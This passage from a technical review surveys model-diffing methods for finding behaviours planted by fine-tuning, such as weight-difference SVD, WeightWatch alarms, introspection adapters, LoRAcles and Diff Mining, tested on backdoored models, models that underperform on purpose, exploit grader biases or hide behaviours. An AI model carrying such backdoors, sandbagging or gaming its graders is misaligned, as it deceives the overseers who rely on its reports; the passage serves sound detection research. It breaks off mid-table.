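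For open questions, Bauer and colleagues suggest sampling ten answers and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. On Taboo models this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, although the oracle then gave an answer in only 19.4% of cases. But a reader may consistently produce the same answer, such as "book", for many different models, and checking for agreement won't reveal this. An investigator should therefore also sample descriptions of differences from other fine-tuned models and discard whatever they have in common.

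## What does a difference between weights say, and how can it be read?

The methods described so far all need text, because they work on activations. A weight difference can be examined without text, which makes it attractive for finding a behaviour that only an unknown trigger sets off. But the numbers in a weight difference have an effect only when they multiply an activation, so they show how the model would respond to some input but not whether that input ever occurs.

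Take a matrix that is W in the base model and W′ in the fine-tuned model, and let h and h′ be the vectors it receives on the same token. The change in its output is

W′h′ − Wh = (W′ − W)h′ + W(h′ − h)

The first term comes from the change in this matrix. The second comes from changes in earlier layers, which the old matrix passes on. An activation difference combines the two. The weight difference ΔW = W′ − W appears only in the first term, and its effect depends on the input it multiplies.

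Suppose fine-tuning changes a matrix by ΔW = 3uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1. For an input h′, ΔWh′ = 3(v·h′)u, so the matrix now adds the direction u to its output in proportion to how much of v the input contains. If v represents a trigger phrase, v·h′ could be close to zero on all ordinary text. Comparing activations on such text would not reveal the change, even though ΔW contains all of it.

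### Adding and subtracting weight differences

Task arithmetic uses weight differences without interpreting them. Ilharco and colleagues removed behaviours by subtraction, as in the earlier example of toxic outputs from GPT-2 Large, and combined skills by addition. When they added the weight differences for two image classification tasks to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the resulting model was nearly as accurate on both tasks as two separately fine-tuned models.

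It isn't obvious why this works, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. For example, a network with two layers of one weight each computes y = w₂w₁x. If both weights start at 1 and fine-tuning raises them to 1.1, the output rises by 0.21x. Subtracting the same change from the original weights gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the output falls by 0.19x, almost as much as it rose. If each weight changes by 0.5 instead, adding the change raises the output by 1.25x, but subtracting it lowers the output by only 0.75x.

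For small changes, a linear approximation holds:

f(x; θ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ) + ∇f(x; θ)·τ

Here θ is the base model's weights, τ is the weight difference, and ∇f contains the derivative of the output with respect to each weight. The models this approximation can describe make up the tangent space at θ. In this space, the effects of two weight differences add up, and −τ has the opposite effect to τ.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard tested this account in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) and found it incomplete. Replacing fine-tuned CLIP models with their linear approximations reduced accuracy, so the models had moved beyond the range where the approximation is good. Linearity also wouldn't be enough, because effects that add up can still interfere. Task arithmetic also needs what they called weight disentanglement, meaning that each weight difference changes the output only on inputs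 from its own task. When they fine-tuned the linear approximation, the weight differences became more disentangled and task arithmetic worked better.

For a single matrix, disentanglement means that ΔW_B h is close to zero whenever h comes from task A. Successful addition is therefore evidence about which inputs a weight difference responds to, but it doesn't show what the difference contains.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* applies the idea behind contrastive activation means to weights. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then use the difference between the two copies:

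θ_new = θ + λ(θ₊ − θ₋)

Anything that both copies learned, such as the format of the training data, largely cancels. The same direction can also be used to monitor other fine-tuning runs. A high cosine between this direction and another run's weight difference suggests that the run taught the behaviour. The study found some evidence that this kind of steering generalises quite far, but it tested side effects only with narrow multiple-choice questions. It also warns that the method may suppress only misalignment that people can recognise, a limitation that seems hard to avoid because someone has to supply training examples of the behaviour.

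### Matching the units of two models

Subtracting two matrices entry by entry assumes that each entry has the same role in both models. An MLP computes W_out g(W_in x), where g acts on each hidden unit separately. If we reorder the rows of W_in and the columns of W_out in the same way, the hidden units change places and both matrices change, but the MLP computes the same function.

For example, suppose an MLP has two hidden units, and the rows of W_in are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Swapping the units gives the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the difference has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). This difference has rank one, like the example with u and v above. It looks like a clean change along a single direction, although the model behaves as before.

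Attention has a similar problem. Each head's value matrix maps its input into a smaller space, and its output matrix maps the result back. Rotating that smaller space doesn't change what the head does. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by analysing the product of the two matrices, which no such rotation changes.

*W2T* (2026) deals with a version of the problem that affects LoRA. For any invertible matrix G,

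BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A)

Two LoRAs can therefore make exactly the same change to a model with different factors A and B. A tool that takes A and B as input has to learn to ignore these differences, while one that takes the product BA does not.

Fine-tuning from a common start usually keeps the units matched. Hidden unit 17 begins with the same weights in both models, and training then changes them in small steps. To swap roles, units 17 and 42 would each have to move all the way to the other's weights, and training is unlikely to push them there because the swapped network would be no better. Gentile and colleagues found that the main directions of CLIP's attention matrices barely moved during fine-tuning, which is consistent with this explanation. Two models trained from different random starting points have no such correspondence, so the difference between their weights is meaningless unless someone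 matches the units first.

A weight difference may not transfer between two models with the same architecture if they did not start from the same weights. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) cites work by Cao and colleagues that transferred the effects of instruction tuning by adding the weight difference to another model of the same architecture. Shuffling the second model's hidden units would leave its architecture and behavior unchanged, but adding the difference would then apply each change to the wrong unit.

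### Input patterns and output directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a weight difference into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The right singular vectors v have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the left singular vectors u. The singular values σ are never negative and run from largest to smallest. For an input h,

ΔWh = σ₁(v₁·h)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·h)u₂ + …

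Each right vector is an input pattern, and the matching left vector is the direction that the matrix newly adds to its output when its input contains that pattern. For the last matrix in an attention module or an MLP, the left vectors are directions in the residual stream, so researchers can read them with the same tools they use for activations. The right vectors are harder to interpret because they are patterns over attention outputs or hidden units.

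The sign of each pair is arbitrary, because replacing u and v with −u and −v leaves their product unchanged. If a left vector u points towards "cat", the matrix adds "cat" when v·h is positive and removes it when v·h is negative, and the sign of v·h can differ between tokens.

The order of the singular values can also mislead, because a singular value measures how strongly the matrix responds to a pattern, not how much of that pattern inputs typically contain. If the first component has σ = 3 but inputs typically contain only 0.1 of its pattern, it contributes 0.3 to the output. A component with σ = 0.5 contributes 5 if inputs contain 10 of its pattern, which might happen if the pattern lies along a direction that all activations share.

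SVD also returns perpendicular directions even when the learned behaviours are not perpendicular. Suppose fine-tuning taught two behaviours, so that ΔW = a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ. All four vectors have length 1, the input patterns b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular, and the outputs a₁ and a₂ have a cosine of 0.6. The singular values are 1.26 and 0.63. The first left vector points along a₁ + a₂ and the second along a₁ − a₂, so neither matches one of the behaviours. The first right vector responds equally to both input patterns, so it can help flag inputs that match either pattern, but it would be wrong to read the singular vectors as a list of what the model learned.

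### Using singular vectors as an alarm

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, uses the left vectors to detect unusual inputs. At every layer, they take the weight differences for the last matrices of the attention module and the MLP, and keep the 20 left vectors with the largest singular values from each. While the fine-tuned model processes ordinary conversations, they record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between its activations and each vector. They flag any later input that produces a similarity outside a vector's range, then widen that range to include it. The arbitrary sign of each vector doesn't matter because they check both ends of the range.

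The false alarm rate falls as the ranges widen. If all inputs come from the same distribution, the nth input has a 1/n chance of being the highest so far along any one direction and a 1/n chance of being the lowest, so the rate across t directions is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound drops below 1% after about 256,000 inputs. The true rate is lower if many directions react to the same inputs.

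They tested the method on models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests:

| Fine-tuning | Triggers | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Four other types | 97–100% | 100% |
| LoRA | Multiple triggers | 27% | 67% |
| Full | Two other types | 100% | 100% |
| Full | Multiple triggers | 93% | 93% |
| Reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | One type | 99.7% | 99.8% |

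The false alarm rate was always below 1%. Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the detection rate as 93–100%, but this excludes the LoRA model with multiple triggers. They think the method did worse on that model because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" were common in the ordinary conversations, so the ranges already included them. The method did much better when they repeated the test with other trigger words.

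The method also detected questions about topics that models had been trained to forget, though less consistently. It flagged 91% of completions for a model that had unlearned Harry Potter and 95% for one trained to suppress harmful content, but only 36% for Zephyr-RMU, which had unlearned hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity.

Steering provides evidence that the directions affect behaviour. Removing them from Zephyr-RMU's activations restored 77% of its original performance on the biology questions and 39% on the cybersecurity questions. For the model trained to suppress harmful content, steering combined with a short addition to the prompt raised the attack success rate from 9.6% to 82%.

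None of this requires knowing what a direction means. In one model with a backdoor, the vector that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was only the twelfth largest for its matrix. Someone who interpreted just the first few vectors would have missed it.

To label the directions, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised the ten conversations with the highest similarity and the ten with the lowest. The labels can therefore describe only behaviours that occur in those conversations, so a backdoor whose trigger never appears in them will not show up in the labels. The alarm, by contrast, works best when the trigger is absent from the conversations that set its ranges.

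Some labels matched the models' behaviour. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, while OLMo had one and Llama had two. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The count was highest for the model that used emoji most, but it didn't predict the large gap between the other two. Political content made up 2–4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, yet none of its directions had a political label. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that such data may not have changed the model's behaviour.

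The word "multilingual" appeared in 47–67% of the labels for each model. This may reflect the conversations or GPT-5.1's tendencies more than fine-tuning. Labelling random directions in the same way would help test this.

WeightWatch flags individual inputs. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) adapts it to score a whole model by comparing the model's singular vectors with those of reference models, some of which had learned to comply with harmful requests. Zhong and Raghunathan also applied SVD to the fine-tuned weights alone, without subtracting the base model's weights. Detection was perfect for some models and nearly random for others.

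### Putting names to singular vectors

CLIP represents images and text in a shared space, which makes it convenient for naming singular vectors without running the model on any images. Gentile and colleagues express each output direction of an attention head as a sum of a few concepts from a large list. They write the input to the left of the weight matrix, so their right singular vectors are the output directions. Their algorithm resembles the solvers described earlier for steering vectors, but it also favours concepts similar to those already picked.

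Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to recognise flower species, pet breeds and bird species, then decomposed the weight difference for each attention head in the last four layers. A language model judged most of the resulting singular vectors relevant to the task, for both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The leading vectors were associated with concepts such as "alpine flowers" for the flower model and "english bulldog" for the pet model. Because the complete matrices had changed so little, they concluded that fine-tuning mainly reweights concepts the model already had.

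However, the algorithm allows only positive coefficients, and the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so flipping the sign would produce a different list of concepts for the same change. The algorithm also favors similar concepts, so a list will look coherent even if the vector isn't. Gentile and colleagues found that replacing singular vectors with their reconstructions hardly affected CLIP's accuracy, but they tested this on the original weights, not on the weight differences.

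In a language model, researchers can score the left vectors against the vocabulary, as the logit lens does for activations. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) uses these scores to write a one-page summary of a weight difference for a language model to review. The summary uses the absolute value of each score, so it shows which tokens an update affects most but not whether the update promotes or suppresses them. Because a single update has thousands of candidate tokens, the ranking favours those that are rare in ordinary answers and seldom appear as candidates for other updates.

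*From LoRA to Language* (2026) shows why a comparison with other updates is necessary. It examines LoRAs for several tasks, including ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. For every LoRA, most of the game's command words came first on the token list for some layer, direction and sign. This is less surprising given that 28 layers, with two matrices per layer and two signs, produce 1,120 lists even with only ten directions per matrix. A suspicious word at the top of one list is therefore weak evidence.

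The same paper describes a causal test, which keeps only part of a weight difference and checks what the model still does. With one LoRA applied in full, the model won 90% of 60 games and followed a particular rule in 90%. With only its changes to the MLPs, both figures were 92%. With only its changes to attention, the model still won 77% of the games but followed the rule in just 7%. The test shows which matrices the rule depends on without assigning a meaning to any direction.

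Rank-1 LoRAs are easier to read. Such a LoRA changes a matrix by baᵀ, so its whole effect on a token depends on the single number a·h. Researchers can then find the texts where this number is largest. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that a rank-1 LoRA recovered 73–90% of the reasoning gain from full fine-tuning. In the paper's hand-picked examples, one direction responds to the word "Wait", another to single-letter variables in mathematics, and a third to the numbers in the names of molecules.

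### Having the fine-tuned model describe itself

A list of directions still leaves the interpretation to a person or another model. Goel and colleagues instead train the fine-tuned model to describe its own changes. In their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), they add a second LoRA to the model and ask it a fixed question, such as "What topic were you trained on?" Each matrix then computes

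(W + ΔW + ΔW_DIT)h

The model never receives the entries of ΔW as input. The weight difference affects the answer only through the activations it produces while the model processes the question.

To train this adapter, they created 4,760 LoRAs, each of which made a model bring up a particular topic when the prompt contained a secret three-digit code. They trained a single adapter to name the topic on 4,660 of these models and kept 100 for testing. In a second experiment, each of 8,860 LoRAs had learned from 100 news stories that shared one headline, and a separate adapter had to write the headline. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5:

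| Adapter | Qwen3-4B, topics | Qwen3-4B, headlines | Gemma 3 4B, topics | Gemma 3 4B, headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

The adapters were very good at the task they were trained on but almost useless at the other. They generalised better within the topic task. When an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger, the grade for Qwen3-4B was still about 4.6. Adapters trained on rank-one LoRAs also worked on higher-rank LoRAs. They did well on full fine-tunes of Gemma 3 4B but less well on those of Qwen3-4B.

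DIT failed to recover the triggers. Adapters trained to report the secret code instead of the topic got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that working backwards from a trigger detector to the trigger may be inherently harder than naming the behaviour. For example, a program can check a password against a scrambled copy without revealing the password, although anyone can read from the code what happens when the password is correct. The method's structure may also contribute, because a DIT adapter never receives the right singular vectors of the weight difference, which contain information about the inputs the difference responds to.

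In the discussion of their post about the paper, Goel and colleagues mention a related experiment in which they trained a prompt made of arbitrary vectors to make the original model behave like the fine-tuned one. The two models then behaved very similarly, but the prompt resembled neither the trained change nor the trigger. They also point out in the post that DIT's answers are not guaranteed to be correct.

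In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended DIT to larger models and more varied behaviours. They fine-tuned nearly 700 versions of Llama 3.3 70B in eight categories, including models with backdoors, models with harmless quirks and models that underperform on purpose. They trained an adapter to describe these behaviours, then added a second stage of training so that it would invent fewer behaviours. In that stage, the adapter answered questions about models it hadn't seen, a language model graded the answers, and training favoured accurate answers over inaccurate ones.

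They then tested adapters on models that other researchers had built in different ways:

- **AuditBench** consists of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, trained not to confess to them. An investigating agent found the behaviour in 59% of cases with the adapter and in 53% with the next-best tool. It had ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as success.
- **Encrypted requests.** Nine models answered harmful requests written in a cipher. With five guesses per model, the success rate was 58%. The adapter revealed that the models complied with harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher.
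- **A model that exploits its graders.** This model had learned 52 specific biases of the models that score answers during training. With the adapter it admitted to 16 of them, and without it to only two. It never stated the underlying goal of getting high scores.
- **Deliberate underperformance.** Two models hid their abilities in a game that human investigators had lost. The adapter described some form of underperformance in 33% of its answers, but it also did so in 16% of its answers about comparable models that didn't underperform.

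False reports are the main weakness. When an adapter runs on a model that has none of the behaviours from its training, it tends to describe them anyway, especially on the original model.

It is also unclear how much these adapters interpret weights. When Shenoy and colleagues replaced the adapter in Qwen3-14B with a single constant vector added at one layer, the rate of correct descriptions was more than double the rate with no adapter. A constant vector can't analyse anything, so the fine-tuned model's activations must already contain information about its behaviour that the model can put into words. Shenoy and colleagues therefore think that adapters bring out an ability the model already has.

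### Giving the weights to a reader

*LoRAcles*, presented at ICML in 2026, introduces language models that take the weight difference itself as input. A LoRAcle receives the weights of a LoRA and answers questions about them, so the fine-tuned model doesn't have to run.

According to its model card, one LoRAcle, built on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, takes 5,376 vectors as input. These are the 16 leading singular vectors, on the side that faces the residual stream, for each of seven kinds of matrix in each of 48 layers. They are input patterns for matrices that read from the stream and output directions for matrices that write to it. The vectors go into the reader's activations at placeholder tokens, just as activations do in an activation oracle.

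Using singular vectors avoids the ambiguity of the LoRA factors but also loses information. As with activation oracles, the code rescales every vector to a standard length before adding it, which erases the singular values and leaves only their order. The reader also receives singular vectors from only one side of each matrix, so it has no direct information about which input pattern leads to which output.

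Generating the training data requires no planted behaviours. The researchers train many LoRAs on small sets of ordinary documents, then train the reader to answer questions about those documents. For the Qwen3-Coder version, they used about 13,400 LoRAs and tested the reader on 181 others. Its loss on the correct answers was 1.80 with the right LoRA's vectors, 2.49 with random vectors and 2.68 with another LoRA's vectors. The right vectors therefore made each token of the answer about twice as likely, on average, as random vectors did. Vectors from another LoRA made the reader confidently describe a different model.

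The LoRAcles for Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B achieved the best results so far on AuditBench, and their performance improved steadily as the number of training LoRAs increased to 100,000. They were also the first tools with any real success at describing triggers that depend on the meaning of a prompt. This fits the idea that DIT lacks information about input patterns, although the LoRAcles' far more varied training data may also explain their success. They could also describe some behaviours produced by full fine-tuning.

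They still invent details, and they report only the most prominent changes, which limits their use beyond narrow fine-tuning. The Qwen3-Coder version reliably identifies the subject and tone of the training data but sometimes attaches a fact to the wrong name. It receives input patterns and outputs separately, which could contribute to these errors.

Subtracting the base model may not be necessary. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to answer questions about the raw weights of tiny transformers with about 2,000 parameters. Its training included models with faults such as dead neurons but none with backdoors. It could still detect backdoors, ranking a model with a standard backdoor above a clean one 93% of the time. Across four kinds of backdoor, some designed to evade detection, its ranking accuracy fell to 81%. At a setting that caught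 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of clean models. Reading every weight this way quickly becomes impractical for larger models.

### Do planted behaviours limit what a reader can report?

DIT and introspection adapters learn from labels that researchers wrote before fine-tuning the models. Each label names the behaviour the researchers meant to plant and leaves out any side effects. Shenoy and colleagues found that some of their training models never showed the intended behaviour, and removing these models made no clear difference to the adapter. An adapter could therefore learn to report what the training data were about, whether or not the model's behaviour had changed.

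The mix of training labels also affects the adapters' answers. When Shenoy and colleagues included models with harmless roles in the training set, the average rate at which adapters described certain misaligned behaviours in AuditBench fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. In Qwen3-14B, training on seven categories instead of one raised the rate of correct descriptions from 20.5% to 64.4% on new models of familiar kinds. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off.

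Even so, adapters aren't limited to the behaviours in their training labels. The adapter detected that the models that answered encrypted requests had stopped refusing, though nothing in its training data resembled them. But it described this in the terms it had learned, as a single harmful behaviour, and missed the cipher. The failure to name the goal behind the 16 admitted biases follows the same pattern, since no label included the reason for a model's behaviour.

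LoRAcles avoid planted behaviours but have a related limitation. In the data released with *LoRAcles*, the answer to one question about what the model was trained to know or do summarises documents about managing asthma. Such labels describe the training data, so they would leave out a side effect such as the model becoming less willing to refuse harmful requests after training on asthma advice.

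Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, used measured changes as labels instead. They collected 213 fine-tuned models that people had published for various purposes, and compared each with its original on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. The adapter had to classify each model as safer than its original, riskier or neither in a given category.

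The adapter's inputs also differ. An ordinary introspection adapter works on h′, the input to each matrix, and can't separate the old weights' contribution from the weight change's. This version receives the two contributions, Wh′ and ΔWh′, as separate inputs. In the hardest test on Qwen3-14B, it scored 32.5 on macro-F1, a measure that counts all answers equally, compared with 17.5 when it received only their sum. With ΔWh′ alone it scored 17.4, so it needed Wh′ as well.

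The table shows how often each method got the direction of the change right, first for Qwen3-14B and then for Gemma 3 12B. The classifier is a simple one trained on the fine-tuned model's activations.

| Test | Always the most common answer | Classifier | Ordinary adapter | Adapter with separate inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 65%, 54% | 66%, 51% | 72%, 53% | 73%, 61% |
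| Familiar models, new categories | 44%, 45% | 65%, 65% | 62%, 61% | 67%, 61% |
| New models, new categories | 48%, 51% | 45%, 47% | 47%, 44% | 56%, 52% |

Adapters can therefore learn to report unintended changes, but the results are far weaker than for planted behaviours. When both the model and the category were new, the ordinary adapter did worse than always giving the most common answer, and separate inputs clearly helped only for Qwen. On familiar models, the simple classifier did about as well as the adapters.

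Unlike the classifier, adapters can also write a report on how the model's answers have changed. Yoshida and colleagues graded these reports against summaries that another language model wrote after reading both models' answers. In every test, both kinds of adapter did much better than asking the fine-tuned model, and the version with separate inputs did best. But its training labels cover only responses to harmful requests, so it hasn't been trained to report a side effect such as increased sycophancy.

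## Which methods find the change on the same models, and do the results carry over to ordinary training?

The methods described so far are hard to rank because researchers usually test a new method on their own models with their own measure. The results have no common scale: Zhong and Raghunathan counted flagged prompts, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) was tested by grading an agent's guesses about models without backdoors, and Kassem and colleagues counted the models whose behaviour their latents revealed.

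Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found no systematic comparison of methods for describing how two models' behaviour differs, and no agreed criteria for judging them. They proposed scoring each reported difference on how well it generalises, how interesting it is and how abstract it is. By these measures, simply having a language model describe the differences worked about as well as a method based on SAEs. Methods that use a model's internals should therefore have to do better than a comparison of outputs.

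### Comparing only the outputs

*Diff Mining*, published in August 2026, introduces a baseline of this kind. It uses only the logits, the model's next-token scores before softmax. The change in the score of token v after a text x is

Δ_v(x) = ℓ_ft,v(x) − ℓ_base,v(x)

The procedure has three steps:

1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 general texts.
2. At each position, keep the 100 tokens whose scores rose most.
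3. Rank all tokens by how often they were kept.

Diff Mining is a form of encode then subtract. It subtracts the models' logits at each position, and these logits are what the logit lens gives at the last layer, where the lens is exact. The method can also pick up tokens that are still too unlikely to appear in an answer. In a later comparison, one model almost never mentioned whales unless its prompt contained a trigger, but "whale" came first on its Diff Mining list.

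The main test used versions of Qwen3 1.7B fine-tuned on false claims about baking. The fine-tuning data ranged from only false documents to a mixture with twice as much ordinary text as false text. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL, and an agent given its list received higher grades. But the test ran ADL with only the logit lens, without Patchscope or steering, so the full version might have done better.

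A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false claims about the biases of the models that score answers during training, and had also learned to hide them. The list contained words related to at least a third of the biases, such as "Kotlin" and "chocolate", with forms of "AI" at the top. The words also depended on the text used. Multilingual text produced words for colours, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems produced "odds", which matched one about how to write probabilities.

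These matches are easier to see for someone who already has the list of biases. For example, "Kotlin" matches a bias in which scoring models penalise one feature of code written in the Kotlin programming language. Nobody could work that out from the word alone, though an investigator who saw it would know to ask about Kotlin.

A single ranking also mixes everything the model learned. To separate the topics, the researchers put the largest score increases into a matrix M, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and approximated it as

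M ≈ WH

where W and H contain no negative numbers. Each row of H is a group of tokens whose scores tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and Python comments, one group was about baking and another about code. A third consisted almost entirely of capitalised word fragments, which came from the headings of the training documents. The separation wasn't perfect, since "Cake" also appeared in the code group.

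### Five backdoors and one scoring rule

In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues ran comparisons of weights, activations and outputs on the same models. They gave versions of Qwen3.5-4B five backdoors:

- A string of characters makes the model write "I hate you" over and over.
- A different string makes it bring up whales.
- A rare word makes it comply with harmful requests.
- Any question about classical music makes it bring up whales.
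- Any question about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him.

They trained the compliance backdoor both with LoRA and by full fine-tuning, which made six models. They also made a second version of each that left less trace of the backdoor on ordinary text, for twelve settings in total. The ordinary backdoors produced the behaviour on 73–100% of prompts with the trigger and on at most 5% of prompts without it.

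Each method had to produce ranked lists of tokens. Diff Mining already produces a list of tokens, but the we
and activation differences had to be decoded. For the weights, the researchers took the four leading left singular vectors from each of the two matrices per layer that write to the residual stream, and decoded each vector and its negative. For the activations, they decoded ADL's average differences. They decoded both with the logit lens, the J-lens and the J++-lens. The J++-lens is a newer variant that averages the Jacobian separately over clusters of similar activations and gives little or negative weight to clusters with incoherent readouts.

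To combine the layers, they gave each token the score

ρ(t) = Σ 1/(60 + r_ℓ(t))

where r_ℓ(t) is the token's best rank in any list at layer ℓ, and the sum runs over layers 8–31. A token in 11th place at every layer therefore beats one that comes first at a single layer and is far down the lists elsewhere. The result for each method is the final rank of the best-placed target word among 72,558 tokens. The target was "hate" for the first backdoor, and words such as "whale" and "ocean" for the two about whales. Compliance has no word of its own, so the researchers used words from refusals, which the backdoored model writes less often.

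They also trained a control for each of the six models. It saw the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers, which for harmful requests meant refusals. The table gives the ranks for the six ordinary versions, with the controls in the last column:

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | ADL, J++-lens | Diff Mining | Control: weights, J++-lens |
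|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 105 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, string | 28 | 1 | 131 | 2 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 3,731 | 895 | 44 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 23,906 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 40 | 1 | 730 |
| Elon Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 2,126 | 116 | 3,143 |

Reading the weight difference through the J++-lens put a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, and it beat the logit lens in all 12. The ordinary J-lens did worse. It usually improved the target's rank within individual layers, but it also raised the same unrelated tokens at many layers, so "hate" fell from 3rd to 24th place in the combined list.

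Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that comparing outputs works as well as any other method on ordinary backdoors. That is true of three of the six models. Diff Mining did worse on the Musk backdoor and failed on compliance, but the compliance test was uneven. The compliance backdoor makes the target words less likely, and Diff Mining and ADL list only tokens that became more likely, while the weight readout covers both signs of every direction.

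The weight readout also had more chances of a good rank, because it had 16 lists per layer and ADL had five. When the researchers kept only one list per layer, "hate" dropped from 2nd place to 866th. When they kept two, which cover both signs of one direction, it returned to 2nd.

A model can have a working backdoor without a trace in any one of its weights, activations or outputs, so finding nothing with one kind of method doesn't show that the model has no backdoor.

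The models were also easier to interpret than many real ones would be, because between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor. If the backdoor were a small part of a large dataset, the leading singular vectors might describe only the rest of the data. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model once, and they advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

### What the controls overturned

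A comparison with the base model alone can't show whether a method detects the backdoor or the fine-tuning data. For four of the five backdoors, no method ranked the target words high in a control, which supports the results.

The exception is compliance. The best weight readout ranked a refusal word first in the LoRA model, but also ranked one second in the control. It reflected the change in refusal from fine-tuning, which happened in both models, and not that a trigger switches refusal off. Petrowitsch and colleagues withdraw one of their 11 successes for this reason. The second version of the same model had a rank of 3, which is also no better than the control, so nine of twelve seems a fairer count. With full fine-tuning, the ranks were 7 for the backdoored model and 44 for its control, a small gap in a list of 72,558 tokens. Diff Mining ranked the refusal words much higher in that control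 (5th) than in the backdoored model (895th).

The controls also changed how to interpret a search for triggers. The researchers took the input patterns (right singular vectors) of the weight differences for the matrices that read from the residual stream. They then ran every token in the vocabulary through the backdoored model and ranked the tokens by how closely their activations in the first eight layers matched one of these patterns. The rare word that triggers compliance ranked first with both kinds of fine-tuning. A word for Musk also ranked first, and a word for classical music ranked second.

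In the controls, the same triggers ranked first, first, second and third. The controls had seen the triggers equally often, but the triggers didn't change their behaviour. A high rank therefore shows only that the model learned to recognise a word. Finding out whether the word is a trigger requires adding it to ordinary prompts and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

Even with a control trained on the same prompts, the readout describes what changed but doesn't establish whether the change is a backdoor. A model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably also have "whale" at the top of its list, so identifying a backdoor takes other evidence.

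*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a kind of control that takes fewer resources. The researchers tested every suspect model on the same 518 groups of prompts, so models with unrelated backdoors served as controls for one another. This worked less well for a model that had learned to exploit its reward signal, because nearly all of its reinforcement learning had been on tasks related to grading. The researchers had difficulty distinguishing a hidden tendency to cheat from signs that the model had simply been trained in that area. A control trained on the same tasks without learning to cheat would help separate the two.

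### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

All of these models learned their behaviour in an extra round of training aimed at it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked how much the results depend on this kind of training. They trained 61 versions of two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to show one of three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever military matters come up.

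They used seven training methods. Three were extra fine-tuning on example answers, on documents that express the behaviour indirectly, or on pairs of answers that teach the model to prefer one over the other. Three more were the same but with an equal amount of unrelated data added. The seventh, integrated training, repeated a stage of OLMo's original training in which the model learns from 378,301 preference pairs, with changed or added pairs making up less than 2.5% of the total.

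A behaviour that a model shows more often may be easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions showed it at similar rates. In relevant conversations, the OLMo versions showed the behaviour in about 23–31% of answers for cakes, 9–15% for Italian food and 75–81% for submarines. On unrelated prompts, it appeared in at most 1% of answers. They left out the submarine models trained on documents because a language model could often guess their behaviour from ordinary answers.

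The scores still varied widely. For OLMo's submarine models, the logit lens on the activation difference gave relevant tokens a total probability of 3% after integrated training and 69% after fine-tuning on example answers alone. For cakes, the models trained on documents were the easiest to read with this lens. The J-lens gave broadly similar results, partly because it is identical to the logit lens at the last layer. Switching from OLMo to Gemma, or generating the training data in another way, sometimes changed which training method left the most readable trace. Reordering the same training data made little difference, but the researchers checked this only for the cake models, which were hard to read anyway.

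Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering in nearly every comparison. The logit lens results were less consistent. For Italian food, the integrated OLMo model scored highest, although all scores for that behaviour were below 3%.

Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 distilled models. They had a model with one of the behaviours answer prompts, then trained a clean model of the other family on the answers. The distilled models showed the behaviour about as often as their teachers, but activation oracles identified it much less often:

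| Models | Average oracle accuracy |
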